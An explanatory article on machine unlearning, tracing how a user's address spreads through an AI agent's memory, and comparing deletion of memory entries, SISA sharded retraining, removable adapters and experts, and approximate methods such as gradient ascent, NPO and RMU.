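# Can deleting a stored fact from an AI agent's memory replace retraining?

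## What is the proposal, and what would count as forgetting?

Machine unlearning is the removal of information from a computer system that has already learned from it. Computer scientists developed the idea for trained models, where removal is slow and hard to check because each piece of training data affects many of the model's numbers. Some AI systems now also learn without any change to the model. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) can write notes on what it has found out and feed them back to the model before the next task. The notes are plain text, so anyone with access can open and delete them. The proposal is that deleting a note could count as unlearning for such agents, with no retraining.

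Whether it could depends on where the information goes after the agent first receives it, and on what one means by forgetting.

### One address, several places

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Any other information it uses must be in its *context*, which is all the text it gets for one answer, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

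Suppose Maria tells a household assistant that she lives at 14 Alder Street. The address stays in the context for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation would start without it. The developers therefore give the assistant an *agent memory*, which is text or other data that the system stores outside the weights and puts back into the context later. The assistant writes "Maria lives at 14 Alder Street", and the system saves the line as an *entry*, one separately stored item.

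*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of memory. Factual memory would include Maria's address, experiential memory holds what an agent has learned about doing its tasks well, and working memory is the workspace for the current task. The proposal came out of work on experiential memory, but most deletion requests from users would probably concern factual memory.

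Once there are thousands of entries, the system cannot paste them all into every context. A common solution is to compute an *embedding* for each entry, which is a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. When Maria asks for a plumber, the system computes an embedding of her request, finds the entries with the closest embeddings, and puts those entries into the context. The system therefore stores the address both as a sentence and as a list of numbers.

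When the entries pile up, the system has the model condense them into a profile, such as "Maria, Alder Street, prefers evening deliveries." The assistant may also write itself a rule, such as "for Maria, try the plumbers north of the river first." The rule does not mention Maria's address, but the assistant would not have written it without knowing where she lives.

Information about the address can also remain in a less visible place, the *KV cache*. While a model processes its context, it computes intermediate results for every fragment of text and uses them to process later fragments. Operators often keep these results in the cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same long text again. The results for the words that follow the address also depend on the address.

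The profile, the embedding and the cached results are all *derived copies*, meaning that they came from an entry and still carry its information. The plumber rule is probably one too, since someone could use it to work out roughly where Maria lives. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same case in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. An old address passes from a record into a profile summary, and from there into a saved response. If an operator deletes only the record, the assistant can still give out the address from the summary or the saved response. They call this split forgetting.

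### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of keeping removable information outside the weights predates today's agents. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) described a version for documents, in which developers keep any text that its owner might later withdraw out of the training data and store it in a database instead. The model looks the text up when needed, and developers delete it on request. Liu thought deletion would then be trivial, but listed several worries about the arrangement. Paraphrases and quotations of the text could remain in the training data. Some things that developers train into models, such as a concise style, may not be things a model can look up. Attackers may find it easier to extract text from the context, and a model with too much of its material outside the weights may be less useful.

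In Liu's version, people decide what goes into the store, and a document such as a newspaper article stays unchanged. An agent's memory is messier because the model writes it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known statement of the proposal for agents. It presents a system called ACE, which keeps a *playbook*, a list of short entries that goes into the model's context before each task. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and two counters for how often the entry seemed helpful or harmful.

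Three roles write the playbook, and in the main experiments the same model played all of them under different instructions. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, including any error messages and sometimes the correct answer, and extracts a lesson. The Curator turns the lesson into new entries, which ordinary code, rather than a model, adds to the list. A clean-up step compares embeddings to find near-duplicates and merges them.

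In one worked example from ACE's instructions, an agent has to add up payments between roommates. It guesses who the roommates are by searching payment descriptions for words like "rent", and gets 79 when the right total is 1,068. The lesson that goes into the playbook is to look up relationships in the phone's contact list, never in payment descriptions.

Ordinary code does the merging because Zhang and colleagues had seen a problem in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites its entire memory at every step. In one run, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that the agent reached with no memory. They call this *context collapse*.

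It is a single case, but an ablation supports it. The agent completed 76.2 percent of one set of tasks with ACE's entry-by-entry updates and 67.3 percent without them. Context collapse also matters for deletion, because a full rewrite can destroy information that nobody asked to remove. It can also merge the remaining information into new sentences, which may leave no single entry to delete. Keeping entries separate at least partly avoids the second problem.

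The main test of ACE used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. Zhang and colleagues averaged four scores: the share of individual tasks completed and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) completed in full, each on a normal and a harder set. Using DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent averaged 59.4 with ACE and 42.4 without it. With ACE, it still averaged 57.2 when the Reflector never saw correct answers, because the agent could learn from whether its code ran. Without such feedback, ACE could lower scores: on a task of labelling financial documents, learning as it went and without correct answers, it scored 67.3, against 70.7 for the model alone.

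Those AppWorld results are no longer the best. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 completed 88.7 percent of normal tasks and 85.4 percent of harder ones with a library of written lessons, chosen by measuring how each one affected success. ACE's comparable scores in 2025 were 76.2 and 57.3 percent. Much of the difference comes from the newer model, which scored 82.1 and 81.1 percent with no lessons.

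Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, report a finding that is more awkward for the proposal and concerns what people can learn by reading a playbook. They had ACE write several playbooks from the same tasks in different orders. In one setting, the agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks and 78.4 with none. In another, the agent scored 69.6 points lower with one of the playbooks than with none.

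One harmful group of entries included a rule that the agent should always hand in a concrete, non-empty answer when it finishes a task. Many of the tasks call for no answer, but the model gave one anyway on 69.0 percent of those tasks when such rules were in its context, compared with 37.5 percent without them. The Reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, and a human reviewer might well have agreed, since the rule sounds like good advice. A person who reads an entry learns what it says, which is often enough to find Maria's address, but learns much less about how it affects the agent's behaviour.

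### What Zhang and colleagues claim

They make the claim in one sentence of the discussion at the end of their paper. Because people can read contexts, they write, ACE "enables selective unlearning", whether for privacy or legal reasons (the rights to erasure in European and Californian law) or because experts in a field have found information to be outdated or wrong. In the next sentence, they call these "promising directions for future work".

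They ran no experiment in which they put a fact into a playbook, let the agent work with it for a while, removed the entry and then checked whether the agent still acted on it. ACE as published also has no obvious place for a deletion request. The Curator's instructions offer only one operation, adding an entry. The paper does describe merging duplicates and pruning when the playbook grows too long, though Pham and colleagues describe ACE as a system that never removes a lesson. Either way, removing duplicates is a different task from finding everything that came from Maria.

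Still, the claim is plausible for the stored entry itself, because a person can read the entries to find the right one and code can delete it without changing the others. A fact in the weights can't be found or removed this way. But the claim doesn't account for copies derived from the entry, and ACE relies on at least one kind of derived copy in practice. Its playbooks are long, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they are affordable because providers reuse cached results. In their cost study, 91.8 percent of the input tokens came from a cache.

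### As if the system had never received the fact

The term "machine unlearning" goes back to 2015, when Cao and Yang wrote in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that a system that forgets should remove the data and undo its effects, so that everything afterwards runs "as if the data had never existed". They were already worried about derived copies, which they called the data's lineage. A member of their lab had lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on it. The lab member deleted the search from the history, but news about the show kept turning up on their phone because the system still acted on what it had inferred from the search.

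Cao and Yang measured forgetting by comparing the system after unlearning with one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. They considered forgetting more complete when the two systems gave the same output on a larger share of test inputs, whether or not that output was correct.

In today's notation, let *D* be the training data, *F* the *forget set* (the data to remove) and *R* the *retain set* (the data whose effect should stay). Let *A* be the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Training involves random choices, so two honest retrainings on the same data give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between distributions of models. *Exact unlearning* requires that

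*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*R*).

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the forget set, but without a guarantee.

Exact forgetting can be fast when a model depends on its data only through a few totals. Some malware detectors, for instance, work from counts of how many harmful and harmless programs contain a given feature, so they can forget a program by subtracting it from the counts. Cao and Yang did this for a detector that took more than a day to retrain, and the update took less than a second. A large language model can't be reduced to a short list of totals, which is why later exact methods such as SISA divide up the training data and retrain only on the part that held the forget set.

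For an agent with fixed weights, retraining is the wrong comparison, because Maria's address never went into training. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the agent's history without the event in question, with the other inputs held fixed where feasible. Write *H* for everything the agent received, *f* for the message with the address, and *S*(*H*) for everything the system has stored as a result, including entries, profile, embeddings and caches. Deletion is then exact if

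Delete(*S*(*H*), *f*) has the same distribution as *S*(*H* without *f*).

This is demanding even for ACE, which keeps its entries separate. The Curator sees the existing playbook and is instructed to add only what is missing. Suppose an early task produced an entry, and ten later tasks taught the same lesson, which the Curator skipped because the playbook already had it. Deleting the early entry would remove the lesson entirely, even though an agent that had never done the early task would have learned it from one of the other ten. Deletion can therefore remove too much, as well as leave derived copies behind.

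The standard also rules out two easier things that people sometimes call forgetting. The first is refusal. An operator could tell the assistant never to reveal where Maria lives, and it might comply every time while still choosing plumbers by her address. Xu and colleagues count this as suppression, since the information may remain recoverable. Liu adds that telling a model to withhold a specific fact, such as an obscure person's address, requires putting that fact into its context, where it may leak.

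An agent can forget a message and still answer correctly. If Maria also sent the assistant an invoice with her address on it, and asked it to forget only the earlier message, an assistant that had never received that message would still know where she lives. A failure to answer does not prove forgetting either, so questioning the agent provides useful evidence but not a conclusive test.

The second is deleting one copy, as the lab member with the *Jeopardy!* problem did. It meets the standard only if nothing else in the system depended on that copy.

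The qualifier "where feasible" is needed because replay is not always possible. If the assistant had not known Maria's address, it would probably have asked for it when she wanted a plumber, and her later messages would have been different. Those messages can't be replayed because she never wrote them. For an agent in a long conversation with a person, then, "as if it had never received the fact" does not always describe a single history, so anyone who tests deletion has to say which of the later messages they kept fixed.

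## How does SISA make retraining cheaper, and does it work for language models?

An operator can usually repeat a training run, even when it can't replay an agent's conversation with Maria. Suppose a language model's training data included a document with her address. The operator removes the document, trains a new model from scratch on the retain set, and discards the old model, which is exact unlearning by definition.

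Retraining also makes the removal easy to justify, which Liu summarizes as "the algorithm is the proof". Different training sets can produce the same weights, so an inspector who sees only the weights can't tell whether a particular document influenced them. (For example, if several points lie exactly on a line, removing one doesn't change the line fitted to the rest.) An inspector who can check that the document was absent from the training run doesn't need to examine the weights.

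Few operators would pay to retrain a language model for each deletion request. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that training a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens took 512 Nvidia H100 processors three days. That is about 37,000 processor-hours, or about $74,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and 7 billion weights is small for a current language model.

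Liu suggests that they could instead collect the requests and satisfy them all at the next scheduled retraining, perhaps once a year. Deletion would then add little cost, but Maria might have to wait a year. Somebody would also have to find every document to remove, which can be hard. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

### Shards, slices and checkpoints

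SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training makes each retraining smaller by limiting how much of the system any one item can affect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced it in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

The main SISA experiments used 20 shards and 50 slices. The operator first splits the training data at random into 20 *shards*, with each item in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training.

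The operator divides each shard into 50 *slices*. The operator trains a model on slice 1, saves a *checkpoint* (a copy of the model's weights), then continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and so on until the last stage covers the whole shard. When someone uses the finished system, all 20 models process the input and ordinary code combines their outputs by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

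Suppose Maria's document is in slice 31 of shard 7. The operator deletes it, goes back to the checkpoint from the end of stage 30, and repeats stages 31 to 50 without it. The other 19 models never processed the document, so they can stay as they are. The operator must also delete the old checkpoints from stages 31 to 50, because they are derived copies.

The rule for combining outputs is deliberately simple. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training another model to learn which of the 20 to rely on for each input, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and the operator might then have to retrain that model too after a deletion request.

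### What the arithmetic allows

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining one model on 5 percent of the data. Slicing reduces the retraining further, though by less than one might expect.

Let *R* be the number of slices. If each stage makes the same number of passes through its data, stage *i* costs *i* units, because it covers *i* slices. The whole run for one shard costs 1 + 2 + … + *R* = *R*(*R* + 1)/2. When the deleted item is in slice *r*, the operator avoids repeating the stages before *r*, which cost *r*(*r* − 1)/2. Averaging over all positions of the item gives a saving of (*R*² − 1)/6, so the share of the run that the operator must repeat is

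2/3 + 1/(3*R*).

With 50 slices this comes to 67 percent. Even with infinitely many slices, the average speed-up from slicing can't exceed a factor of 1.5, because the late stages cover nearly all the data and the operator almost always has to repeat them. Sharding and slicing together reduce the expected computation for one deletion to about 3.4 percent of a full retraining.

SISA reduces retraining but needs a lot of storage for checkpoints. Twenty shards with 50 slices each need 1,000 checkpoints, which would take up about 14 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each.

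The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. Let *S* be the number of shards and *K* the number of items to delete, each equally likely to be in any shard. A given shard escapes one deletion with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*).

With 20 shards, 10 deletions affect about 8 of them, 20 affect about 13, and 60 affect about 19. An operator who handles 60 requests in one batch therefore retrains almost everything. Handling them one at a time doesn't help, since 60 retrainings of 5 percent each add up to three full ones. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly conclude that SISA saves little retraining beyond about three requests per shard.

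The speed-ups reported for SISA follow this pattern. The researchers measured retraining work by counting how many training examples the system had to process again, after checking on three datasets that training time grows in proportion to that number. In each case, they deleted about 0.003 percent of the data at once and compared SISA with retraining a single model from scratch. The sharding-only column below comes from the formula above.

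| Dataset | Items deleted | Speed-up expected from sharding alone | Reported speed-up with slicing | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photos, 100 categories) | 4 | 5.4 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records, 2 categories) | 8 | 3.0 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 categories) | 18 | 1.7 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

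The speed-up falls as the number of deleted items rises, even though the deleted share of the data stays the same, which matters for large training sets. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten as evidence that requests concern only about one item in a million. But a training set of a billion documents would still have 1,000 deletions, enough to affect all 20 shards unless the operator retrained many times along the way.

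Using more shards leaves each model with less data to learn from. Differences in the amount of data per category also explain why the accuracy losses vary so much. A shard of SVHN has thousands of examples of each digit, while a shard of ImageNet has only about 64 photos per category. The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses.

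Bourtoule and colleagues found two ways to reduce the trade-off. One was to start every shard's model from the same pretrained model. When they pretrained on ImageNet and then used SISA with 10 shards on a smaller image dataset, accuracy fell by only about 4 points, and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. But SISA can't remove the influence of any pretraining data, because every shard's model depends on it.

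The other was to put people who are likely to request deletion into the same few shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents requested deletion at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point. An operator would need to predict who will ask, and Bourtoule and colleagues worry that grouping people this way could make the model's predictions less fair.

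*IDSISA* (2026) groups training items into shards by their estimated influence, so a typical deletion request affects 4 or 5 of 10 shards, compared with 8 or 9 under random assignment. Its experiments used small networks for images and sequences, not language models.

### One fact in many documents

A single request may involve several documents, not just one as assumed so far. Maria's address might appear in a forum post, a scraped directory and a court record, each possibly in a different shard. The same formula still applies, so if ten documents contain the address, removing it means retraining about 8 of 20 models.

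That holds only if the operator finds all ten documents. SISA guarantees only that the documents on the operator's list no longer influence the system. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that information about a deleted item can sometimes still be inferred from the other items in the dataset. A model could infer Maria's street from her neighbours' posts. Full retraining has the same limitation, because deleting a record does not always remove the fact it contains.

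### When people react to the model

SISA's guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on what the system has revealed. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) prove in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA is exact under this condition and can fail badly without it.

Their example uses a dataset in which every item occurs twice, and a SISA system with three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for items in its own shard and a blank for anything else. The system takes a majority vote, so it labels an item correctly only if the item's two copies are in different shards, which is true of about two-thirds of the items.

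Suppose everyone whose item the system labels correctly now asks for deletion. After the operator complies, only items with both copies in the same shard remain, and the system mislabels all of them. A fresh training run would shuffle the remaining data and label about two-thirds of those items correctly. Although the operator has deleted every requested item, the system behaves very differently from a retrained one because the way the remaining data is split still reflects the deleted items.

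The example is artificial, but it represents a realistic situation. Gupta and colleagues imagine that security researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in a training set, and those people then ask for deletion. They also demonstrated the failure on image classifiers with two and six shards. A network tends to be overconfident about items it was trained on, so they guessed each item's shard by finding the model most confident about it. They then deleted items from only half of the shards and could distinguish the resulting system from a retrained one.

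Adding modest random noise during training was enough to defeat this attack, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Gupta and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a general remedy, in which the system adds noise to its published answers so that they reveal little about how it split the data. They concede that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even the stricter definition of unlearning doesn't ensure deletion, because someone who saw a record before its removal can put it back in coded form through later requests to edit the dataset.

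It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Liu mentions a related problem, that repeated deletions can leave the shards more uneven than a fresh split would, but considers it too subtle to spoil the benefits of exact unlearning. That seems right for a single request from Maria, but less safe to assume when thousands of people ask for deletions after the same news about a model.

### From image classifiers to language models

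SISA was first tested on classifiers, which take much less compute to run than language models and whose votes are easy to count. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) analyzes the tradeoff for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. With *n* shards, a deletion requires repeating only part of one shard's training, about half on average if training passes through the data once. But every answer takes *n* times as much compute, because all *n* models have to process the question. For a popular assistant with 20 shards, the extra compute for answering questions would probably exceed the savings on deletion very soon.

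The operator could combine the models' weights into a single model instead, but that seems to work less well. Shi and colleagues compared several ways to combine language models that started from the same public model and were trained separately on mathematics, code and educational text. Averaged over 24 tasks, the public model scored 36.9. Averaging the weights gave 39.6, and averaging the output probabilities, which is close to what SISA does, gave 43.4. A single larger model trained on all the data at once, using more computation, scored 51.5.

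Two recent reviews are pessimistic about using SISA itself at this scale. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls its overhead prohibitive for large language models, and *SoK* (2026) concludes that better partitioning and more efficient retraining have not removed the basic conflict between scale and the resources deletion requires. These limits are a large part of the motivation for approximate unlearning. Still, two lines of work have kept SISA's central idea of confining each piece of data to a part of the system that the operator can remove.

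**Sharded adapters.** *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, a system that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains *adapters*, small sets of additional weights attached to the model's layers. S3T trains the adapter on the last layer using slice 1, then freezes it and trains the next adapter using slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. If someone asks to delete an item in slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters for slice 3 and every later slice. The adapters for slices 1 and 2 keep working without any retraining.

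A deletion from slice 1 would disable everything, so S3T trains several versions in advance with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the operator uses the last version, where slices 2, 3 and 4 came first and their adapters still work. After a further deletion from slice 2, the best remaining version is the third, where the adapters for slices 3 and 4 still work. The operator retrains only when some shard has no usable version left.

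Switching off the adapters removes the influence of the deleted item and of everything else in that slice. A model retrained on the full retain set would still have learned from the rest of the slice, so S3T doesn't strictly meet the definition of exact unlearning, although Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the term.

Training slice by slice seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama2-13B scored 51.6 with S3T and 51.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama3-8B scored 59.6 with S3T and 59.2 without it. The gap was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, where Llama2-7B scored 43.0 with S3T and 46.3 without it.

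The evidence on deletion itself comes from image classifiers. Across 1,000 deletion requests, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and full retraining took 25 times as long. The experiments don't show whether those savings carry over to language models, though they may well. S3T also covers only the fine-tuning data, so switching off adapters won't remove Maria's address if it was in the pretraining data.

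**Removable modules.** Shi and colleagues' FlexOlmo extends the idea to pretraining. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which some layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, they first train a public model on unrestricted data. Each data owner then freezes a copy of that model and trains one new expert and its router entry on only the owner's data. Developers can later remove a dataset by deleting its expert and router entry.

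The full version of FlexOlmo combined the public model with seven experts, including ones for news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best other method of combining separately trained models. But in the smaller comparison with three experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, which was 3.7 points below the model trained on all the data together. That model used about twice as much computation. A version trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo, on half the data, scored 46.3.

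When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. This shows that removal does limited damage, but they didn't test whether anyone could still extract news articles afterwards. They ran an extraction test on the mathematics data, with its expert still in place. Given the first 32 tokens of a document, FlexOlmo reproduced a close match to the original for 0.7 percent of documents. The public model, which had never trained on these documents, did so for 0.1 percent, apparently because some openings have a predictable continuation. A test for leakage after deletion therefore needs a comparison with a model that never trained on the data.

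The best-performing version slightly complicates removal. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues tuned the whole router together on public documents that resembled each owner's data. The router entries that remain after a removal were therefore adjusted while the removed expert was present. For strict removal, the operator would have to repeat this tuning or skip it from the start, which would give an average of 51.3 instead of 52.4.

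A more serious limit is that FlexOlmo can only remove an expert's entire dataset without retraining. It can drop all of Reddit at once, but to delete one of Maria's posts, the operator would have to retrain the Reddit expert on the rest of its 50 billion tokens. That is 5 percent as much data as the public model was trained on, the same share as one of 20 shards. If her address is in the public data, the operator has to start by retraining the public model, which every expert depends on.

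Later systems have changed the design in ways that affect removal. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces the full experts with small adapters attached to the public one, which should reduce the storage each removable part needs. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the approach to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, didn't work there. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with frozen layers and 46.4 without. The method therefore lets each expert change its own copy of the shared layers and averages the copies afterwards. Removing an expert no longer removes all the influence of its data, because that data also affected the average. An operator can recompute the average without the removed expert's copy, but only if they kept the separate copies.

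### Comparing the old model with the new one

If the operator retrains from scratch without Maria's document, the new model contains no trace of it. But someone may have kept the old model, and a person with both models can compare them.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested what such a comparison reveals. They fine-tuned language models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 10 percent of the data. The attacker knows the beginning of each deleted text and tries to reconstruct the rest word by word. For each possible next word, the attack computes a score from the probabilities *p* that the two models assign to it:

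log *q* = log *p*(old) + (*w* − 1)(log *p*(old) − log *p*(new)).

Because *w* is greater than 1, the score favours words that became less likely after the deletion. Suppose the old model gives "Alder" a probability of 20 percent as the name of Maria's street and "Station" 30 percent, while the new model gives "Alder" 1 percent and "Station" still 30 percent. Someone with only the old model would guess "Station". With *w* = 2, "Alder" scores 0.2² / 0.01 = 4 and "Station" scores 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3, so the attack picks "Alder". A filter excludes words that were very unlikely under the old model, since their ratios can be large by chance.

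On a set of BBC news articles, using the small model Phi-1.5, the attack recovered the rest of the text exactly in 22.4 percent of cases, compared with 10.1 percent for the old model alone and 0.4 percent for the new model alone. For the larger Llama2-7B, which had memorised more to begin with, the attack raised the old model's rate by less, from 38.4 to 43.8 percent. Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on invented medical notes, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. Using both models gave a rate of 21 percent, compared with 14 percent for the old model alone and zero for the new one.

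These tests give the attacker considerable advantages. In the news test, the attacker already knows the first half of each passage, and the fine-tuning sets were small enough for the models to memorise a fair amount. Wu and colleagues didn't test removal from pretraining data, where removing one document among billions would probably make a smaller difference between the old and new models. The old model also leaks on its own. But the results show that exact deletion can make the leak worse, because an attacker can compare the two models to see what the operator removed.

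Neither of the defences they tried worked well. Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times as much as the operator had deleted, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding noise during training could bring recovery down to roughly the level of the old model alone, but by then the new model had lost most of what it had gained from fine-tuning. An operator can delete the old checkpoints, including those that SISA saves, but if the model's weights were released publicly, other people may already have copies. The attack can also work with output probabilities that someone saved from an online service before the deletion.

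## How well do methods that adjust a trained language model forget?

If retraining is too expensive and the model wasn't built from separately trained shards, the operator is left with approximate unlearning. This takes only a few passes through the forget set instead of a new training run. But it doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the data, so operators have to rely on tests of the adjusted model, and good tests have turned out to be about as hard to design as good methods.

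### Training in reverse

Training uses a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. For question-answer pairs it is

*L*(*F*) = average over *F* of −log *p*(answer | question).

Training computes the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. *Gradient ascent* instead moves them along the gradient of the loss on the forget set, *L*(*F*), which is the same as minimising −*L*(*F*). If the forget set contains the question "Where does Maria live?" with the answer "14 Alder Street", each step makes that answer less likely.

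The formula has no built-in stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit and the steps don't shrink once the answer is already very unlikely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024; not the team behind ACE) ran gradient ascent on its own and found that the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

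Two common remedies add a term for the retain set. *Gradient difference* minimises

−*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*),

so the model gets ordinary training on the retain set while gradient ascent works on the forget set. The *KL-regularised variant* minimises

−*L*(*F*) + average over *R* of KL(original ‖ current).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original and current models' predictions for the next token. It is the sum, over every possible token *w*, of *p*(original, *w*) × log(*p*(original, *w*) / *p*(current, *w*)), and it is zero only when the predictions are identical. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the retain text itself, while the KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, including any mistakes.

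### Maria's neighbours

A toy model shows why it is hard to lower one fact's probability without disturbing others. Suppose the model completes "Maria lives on" with "Alder Street" with log-odds *m* + *c*, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't. The number *m* is specific to Maria, while *c* applies to everyone in town and reflects how common the street is as an address. Ben and Carla also live on Alder Street, and each has a personal number like Maria's. If all three personal numbers are 5 and *c* is −2, the model gives "Alder Street" a probability of 95 percent for each person. If it had never trained on Maria's address, *m* would be 0 and the probability for her would be 12 percent.

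Gradient ascent on Maria's sentence changes *m* and *c* equally, because the loss depends only on their sum. It lowers each by 2.5 to bring her probability down to 12 percent. This also lowers Ben's probability to 62 percent, although nobody asked to remove anything about him. The output for Maria now matches that of a model that never trained on her address, but *m* is 2.5 rather than 0. Half of what the model had learned about her is still in the weights, offset by a *c* that is too low.

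When the retain set includes Ben, gradient difference can keep his score at 95 percent while Maria's drops to 12 percent. But the score for Carla, whom the operator didn't think to include, falls to 79 percent, and a third of Maria's number remains.

A real model spreads each fact over many weights, and nobody can tell which part of them stores the facts about Maria. Still, experiments show the same pattern. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used gradient difference to make a model forget some invented authors. Its answers about other invented authors worsened sharply, those about real authors worsened less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. They call this *knowledge entanglement*.

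The forget set's wording is a further limitation. The loss covers only one question about where Maria lives, so a model may still be able to use other weights to answer which bus stop is nearest to her house, or who lives at 14 Alder Street.

### Two gentler methods

Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) to slow the collapse. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred response and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

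(2/*β*) × average over *F* of log(1 + *r*^*β*),

where *β* is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight of 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*). At the start *r* is 1 and so is the weight, which means NPO begins as gradient ascent. Now suppose that each of the 30 tokens in an answer has become half as likely. With *β* = 0.1, *r*^*β* is 1/8 and the weight is down to 2/9. The update therefore fades for answers that the model has mostly stopped giving, and the loss can't fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

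The fading may also leave more of the targeted data in the model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods' gradients and found that gradient ascent removes this data more strongly than NPO does. NPO also doesn't specify what the model should say about Maria instead. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that the method needs no replacement answer, which saves the operator work but makes the result harder to predict.

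*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's internal processing, not on its answers. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. RMU minimises

average over *F* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *s*·*u*‖² + *α* × average over *R* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖².

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), *h*(*x*) stands for the current activations at one chosen layer, *h*₀(*x*) for the original model's activations at that layer, and *u* for a fixed random direction. The constant *s* sets how far to push the activations, and *α* sets how strongly to preserve the activations for other text. The first term makes text on the forgotten topic produce meaningless activations, and the second keeps those for other text as they were.

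*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the unlearning method RMU, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons topics. In an early version, RMU pushed activations away from those for "You are an expert at [topic]" and towards those for "You are a novice at [topic]". It changed the weights of only three layers, which saves memory but leaves information in all the other layers unchanged, a reason to doubt how well the method forgets. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU perturbs activations without regard to which features they carry, which is a problem when wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap.

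### Measuring against a model that never learned the facts

For most real facts, nobody has a model retrained without the data to be forgotten to compare with, and it isn't always clear how such a model would behave. Liu asks, for example, how a language model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician.

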